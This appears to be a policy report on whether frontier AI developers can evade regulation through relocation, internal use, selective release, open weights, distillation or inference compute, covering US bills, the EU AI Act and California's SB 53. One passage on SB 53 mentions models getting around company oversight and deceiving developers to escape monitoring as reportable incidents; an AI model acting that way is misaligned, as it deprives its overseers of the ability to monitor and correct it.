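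The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. California's attorney general allowed the restructuring in October after negotiating conditions, and he announced that OpenAI had also committed to stay in the state.

None of these threats led to a departure, and none involved moving frontier training to another country. They may still have influenced legislators. Redwood Research argues that companies will no longer be able to bargain with the threat of relocation, but a threat can work if officials believe it, even if the company couldn't carry it out. Moving an office from California to Texas is also much easier than moving a company out of the United States.

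### If Washington limited training

A federal limit on training would give developers a much stronger reason to leave. In September 2026 OpenAI called for binding federal rules and said voluntary commitments were no longer enough, according to The Standard's *In shift, OpenAI calls for US rules on powerful AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same month that developers must improve their models more slowly.

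Several bills would do more than require disclosure. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also proposes a permanent ban on developing superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

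A third bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. A construction moratorium is the easiest kind of limit to escape by relocating, since a company could build its next cluster in Finland or Canada instead. To prevent this, the bill would bar advanced chip exports to countries without comparable AI laws, according to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. The export restriction would do more than the moratorium to keep training from moving.

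These bills will be hard to enact. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump rejects new guardrails, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes cast. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A separate Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

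If such a limit passed, the concentration of compute would make it easier to enforce. Five developers do most American frontier training, largely in data centres that they or a few other American companies own. The government could order both the developer and the owner of the chips to comply, since both would have contracts, bank accounts and executives in the United States. If the order applied to the company rather than the site, it could also cover a training run in Norway or Abu Dhabi.

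Checking compliance would be harder than delivering the order. Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two days, so an inspector who visited once a month could easily miss it. The government would need continuous records from the data centre and employees willing to report violations. Cutting off electricity would stop a forbidden run, but also the chips that serve customers.

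### Displacement to Chinese developers

An American limit would not bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's very uncertain estimate of Chinese compute is roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and 100,000 of these would be enough to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month. Chinese companies could therefore keep training large models during an American pause, even if the United States prevented all its own companies from leaving.

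Chinese developers would not necessarily take the lead during a pause. Part of their progress may come from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has often warned about DeepSeek and other foreign developers doing this. Distillation helps a developer catch up, but it becomes less useful once there is no better model to learn from. To move ahead, Chinese developers would have to make more of the advances themselves, with less computing power than American companies have.

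How long the pause lasted would therefore matter a great deal. Disclosure rules are unlikely to change who leads, but a year without large training runs could, especially if Chinese developers were already close.

Customers could also switch to Chinese models before China had the best one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, says cheaper Chinese open-weight models are already eroding American developers' commercial advantage. If Washington restricted American training but not the use of foreign models, American cloud companies could sell access to DeepSeek's models from their own data centres, and business could move to models trained in China without any chips leaving the United States.

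President Trump uses the fear of losing to China as an argument against restrictions in general. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told TechRadar that technology lobbyists had used China as a "boogeyman" for more than a decade (*'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*). Companies have an obvious interest in the argument. It is weak against disclosure rules, but it has to be taken seriously against a long pause, whoever makes it.

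Export controls could slow displacement by limiting how many chips Chinese developers can buy or rent. The approvals for Chinese buyers would have the opposite effect. If all 880,000 chips had arrived and each had matched an H100 in performance, they would have added nearly a third to ChinaTalk's estimate. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties want tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill, and an American pause would make those controls more important.

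An agreement with China would address the problem more directly. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. Amodei took a similar position on slowing down in February. The proposed ban on superintelligence would direct the US government to seek international agreements, according to the office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Washington could use its power over American companies to keep its side of such an agreement, but it would need China's cooperation to check what was running in Ulanqab or Horinger.

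## Deployment and release decisions

If training is hard to move, companies can exploit differences between countries' rules mainly when they deploy or release a model. This holds for decisions about who may use a model, which a developer can change within hours. It holds less well for running the model for the public, which, like training, takes huge numbers of scarce chips. Some of the most valuable uses also take place inside the company, where it is often unclear whether the law treats the model as deployed.

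### Five choices

A developer with a working model decides whether to keep it for its own staff, which customers and countries to serve, whether to publish the weights, and where to put the servers.

These choices need very different numbers of chips. A model with one trillion weights performs about two trillion operations per token if it uses all its weights, so an H100 running at 20 per cent of its peak speed handles about 100 tokens a second. If a company's 5,000 employees each used 5 million tokens a day, mostly by giving the model long programming tasks, they would keep about 2,900 H100s busy. A public service with 100 million daily users at 10,000 tokens each would need about 116,000 H100s, more than Huawei's whole site at Horinger.

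| Choice | Chips the developer needs | What a change takes | EU duties on models begin | California's transparency report is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Dozens to thousands | New staff permissions | Disputed | Never, though other duties apply |
| Selected customers | Depends on their use | A new access list | When the first EU customer gets access | When the first outside customer gets access |
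| Hosted service in some countries | Over 100,000 for a mass market | Opening or blocking a country, at the cost of its sales | When the service opens in the EU | When the service opens anywhere |
| Open-weight release | Almost none, since users supply their own | One upload, which nobody can reverse | When the weights become available in the EU | On release |
| Server location | The same number in any country | Minutes to copy the model, but much longer to find chips | No effect | No effect |

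A developer that plans to sell a very capable model in the EU has to act earlier than the table suggests. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, meaning risk serious enough to affect the whole Union market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The code of practice that accompanies the Act also asks providers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission considers this lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run.

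Some European duties can therefore begin while a cluster in Texas is still training the model, but they may never begin if the developer doesn't intend to sell the model in Europe. A developer can change its sales plan much more easily than it can move a cluster.

### Internal use under the EU AI Act

In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses, but finds several ways to argue that it does. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". An American developer that gave its Dublin office an internal coding assistant would arguably be doing that. The Dublin staff's use of the system could also make the company a deployer in the Union. Even if nobody in Europe used the system itself, the Act could apply if European staff used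 output the company sent them, such as research results.

These arguments concern AI systems, the software built around a model, and lead to fewer duties than one might expect. The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring, which would usually exclude a research assistant. The duties to evaluate a model for systemic risk and protect it from theft apply to providers of general-purpose models, and only for models on the Union market.

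Under Recital 97, a model used inside the company that built it may count as being on the market. The recital says a model should count when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo considers this the more persuasive argument, because a model is of little use inside a company until software gives it tools, files and permissions. Almost any frontier model in serious internal use would therefore be part of a system.

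But the same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Under the European Commission's FAQ, internal use likewise counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for a product or affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that wrote most of the code for a chatbot on sale in Germany might well be essential, while one that tested ideas for a chatbot two generations away might not be.

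The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which suggests that the exclusion was not meant for frontier models. But its next sentence excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer could argue that its internal model fits that description. On balance, the text supports covering a frontier model that European staff use every day, but recitals only guide interpretation, and no court appears to have ruled on the point.

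Another exemption covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets its limits by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats research as scientific if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, and it treats work to improve production as product-oriented. By this analogy, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but a model that helped design the company's next product would not. He admits that the analogy has problems, since some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are very large.

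All of these routes require some connection with Europe. An American developer could give the internal model only to its staff outside the Union and keep the results away from its European offices. This would be regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense, and the developer wouldn't have to move any chips.

### Internal use under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 is clearer. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so internal deployment doesn't count as deployment. Giving the model to an outside company mainly to evaluate it doesn't count either. A developer that does only these things never has to publish a transparency report on the model.

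A large developer's published safety framework must still explain how the company reviews risks before it uses a model extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. It must also report certain incidents, such as a model deceiving the developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

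These duties leave the company a lot of discretion. The California Legislature exempted the summaries from public records requests, and developers set their own thresholds for what counts as dangerous. But the law also covers models that are never released to customers.

New York's law and the Illinois filing requirement also cover models operating in the state, which could include internal use there. China's measures cover only public services, so they are the easiest to avoid by keeping a model internal.

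### What developers gain before release

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. Some of the work may have used models that customers could already buy. Still, the figure suggests that a developer can benefit greatly from a model without selling access to it.

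OpenAI's mathematics project is a clearer example because the company benefited from a model it had not released. In October 2026 it published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, along with 722 manuscripts that the model had produced. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the other results could contain errors. The company gained publicity and possibly some important mathematics.

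Under SB 53, publishing a model's output doesn't make the model available to anyone, so the manuscripts alone wouldn't have required a transparency report. The position under EU law is less certain. A mathematician in Paris who builds on one of the proofs is arguably using an AI system's output in the Union, but that would mostly trigger the EU's rules for AI systems, which impose few requirements on one that proves theorems.

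Companies usually have a new model for only a short time before the public does. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones in early 2026. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. A developer that uses each new model to build the next one benefits from even a two-month lead each time.

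A company that has spent billions on a model wants to sell it, so it normally does so eventually, and the market-based duties then apply. Internal use can help a company get through a temporary ban, but it is a poor way to escape regulation permanently unless the model's help with research is worth more than the lost sales.

### Selected customers and selected countries

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows that a developer can give different users different levels of access to the same model. OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It then paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it began giving access to a limited set of organisations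 on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and customers of its API and two cloud services were due to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a separate programme called Daybreak is meant to offer some users weaker restrictions.

OpenAI didn't need a different cluster for each group, only different permissions and safeguards. The legal consequences can still differ. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time the first outside organisation can use a new model, wherever that organisation is. EU duties would start then too if one of the early customers were in the Union, and later if none were.

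A developer can't avoid those duties by choosing an unusual sales channel. Freshfields lists the Commission's examples of ways to place a model on the market, which include offering it through a programming interface, a cloud service or a mobile app, and installing a copy on the customer's own machines. A free service counts too, and so would a single contract with a bank in Frankfurt.

Withholding a model from a whole region is the clearest form of regulatory arbitrage in deployment, but companies may also do it because demand is weak or servers are short. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models, which process pictures as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The Llama 3.2 licence that September withheld the multimodal models from people and companies based there. Meta's complaint was about data protection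 law rather than the AI Act. Weak demand is an unlikely reason, because Meta kept offering text-only models in the EU, and a server shortage is also unlikely, because users ran the models on their own hardware. Meta also planned to release the multimodal models in Britain, whose data protection law is nearly identical, which suggests that it was worried about how EU regulators would apply the law. It could also have wanted to put pressure on European legislators. A stronger test would be whether a company releases a model soon after regulators settle the question it complained about.

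### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights takes the developer almost no computing power, because each user supplies the chips to run them. Once others have copied the weights, the developer can't add a safeguard to those copies, block a country from using them, or withdraw the model.

An open licence can exclude a region, as Meta's did, but the exclusion depends on users obeying it, since anyone in Lisbon can get a copy from someone in São Paulo. The exclusion can still change who is legally responsible. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company builds the model into a product for sale there, that company becomes the model's provider. The developer's duties then pass to a business that didn't train the model and may know little about how it was made.

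Releasing a model openly reduces its provider's obligations under the AI Act, but not for frontier models. Providers of free and open models don't have to prepare technical documentation or appoint a European representative, though they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The European Commission says this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

Of the five choices, open release weakens national control the most, because a government that wants to stop people from running the model has to find them one by one. It is also the least useful to a company that may want to change its plans later. If a country's rules become too expensive, a developer can withdraw a hosted service, but it can't recall thousands of downloaded copies.

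### Where the servers are

Moving its servers does little to help a company avoid the main AI laws, because those laws apply where its customers are. Server location matters more for privacy law, police access to data and any future rules that apply to inference itself.

If a country restricted inference on its territory, a developer could copy the model abroad in minutes, but finding somewhere to run it would be harder. The public service in the earlier example needs 116,000 H100s, and few countries have that many to spare. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users, so moving that work abroad would be about as big a move as relocating its research and training.

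Serving a model is easier to move than pretraining, because each copy can run separately on a few dozen chips. A company could therefore serve its users from 50 medium-sized data centres in ten countries, including some with older chips. It could move its most important customers first and the rest as capacity became available.

Chips are one limit, and a developer's home government is another. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that a developer can choose freely among foreign markets only while its home government lets it serve them.

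### Training that continues after release

Training and deployment overlap, although the argument treats them as separate stages, and some of the later training needs much less compute than a frontier cluster provides. From outside a data centre, generating attempts for reinforcement learning looks like serving customers. A developer could use what it calls an inference centre to generate these attempts every night for the next version of its model.

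California and the EU both count a developer's later training when it splits the work this way, but a legal gap can appear when a different company does the later work. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 10<sup>26</sup> operations, another company could add 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> without becoming a provider, even though that is three times the threshold at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Even above one third, the modifier has to document only its changes and new data.

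Distillation could also let a developer avoid compute thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer that trains a very large "incognito" model, never sells it, and uses it to teach a smaller model that it does sell. The smaller model might match the larger one with as little as a tenth of the training compute. If the larger model took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, the smaller one could take 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below the EU threshold.

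The AI Act closes part of this gap. Its recital 111 counts the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, so the computing power used to produce the teacher model's answers would be added to the student model's total. But the recital doesn't mention the much larger amount used to train the teacher. California would still regulate the developer if the teacher exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but a student below that level would not be a frontier model and would need no transparency report.

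A developer could keep the teacher model in Texas and train the student model abroad. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take 10,000 H100s about a month at 40 per cent of peak speed, and many more countries have 10,000 chips than have a million. But the student would depend on a frontier model for its abilities, so somebody would still need a frontier cluster to train that model first.

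### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can also get better answers from an existing model by letting it use more computation on each one. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. This works particularly well in programming and mathematics, where software can often check whether an attempt succeeded.

Pistillo and Villalobos roughly estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than usual on each answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Most abilities stop improving beyond that point, but mathematics and programming continue to improve. For these, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

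On this estimate, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations could match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. It would fall below both the EU and Californian thresholds, and training it in about a month would take 1,000 H100s instead of 100,000. This seriously challenges the idea that only a frontier cluster can produce frontier abilities.

The extra computation is needed later, when people use the model. By Pistillo and Villalobos's figures, the small model normally needs about 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token and the large one about 10<sup>12</sup>. With 100 to 1,000 times more work, the small model would need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>. The extra inference would use up the computation saved on training after answers that would have taken the large model about 1 to 11 trillion tokens. The public service in the earlier example produces a trillion tokens a day, so the saving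 would last between one and eleven days. The 5,000 employees use 25 billion a day, so for them it would last between 40 days and more than a year.

The trade therefore suits a company that wants a very capable model for a small group, such as its own researchers, and makes little sense for a mass-market product. It also makes location less important, since a developer could spread the attempts over many small sites, as in reinforcement learning, though it may need at least as many chips in total.

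The exchange rate between inference and training compute is a weak basis for precise predictions. It comes from a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI, made before companies began training models to reason at length, and it relies on experiments that weren't designed to measure it. In one set of results, ten times as many attempts helped only as much as five times the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also miscalculate in their own example, treating an increase from 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> as a thousandfold instead of ten-thousandfold.

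One proposal would add the equivalent of a model's extra inference to its training total. That would be hard to apply, since the same model can spend a second on one question and an hour on the next. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* expresses doubt that the EU's phrase "cumulative" training compute could cover reasoning at the time of use. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's definition has no such alternative, so a small model that reasons for a long time would remain outside SB 53 however capable it became.
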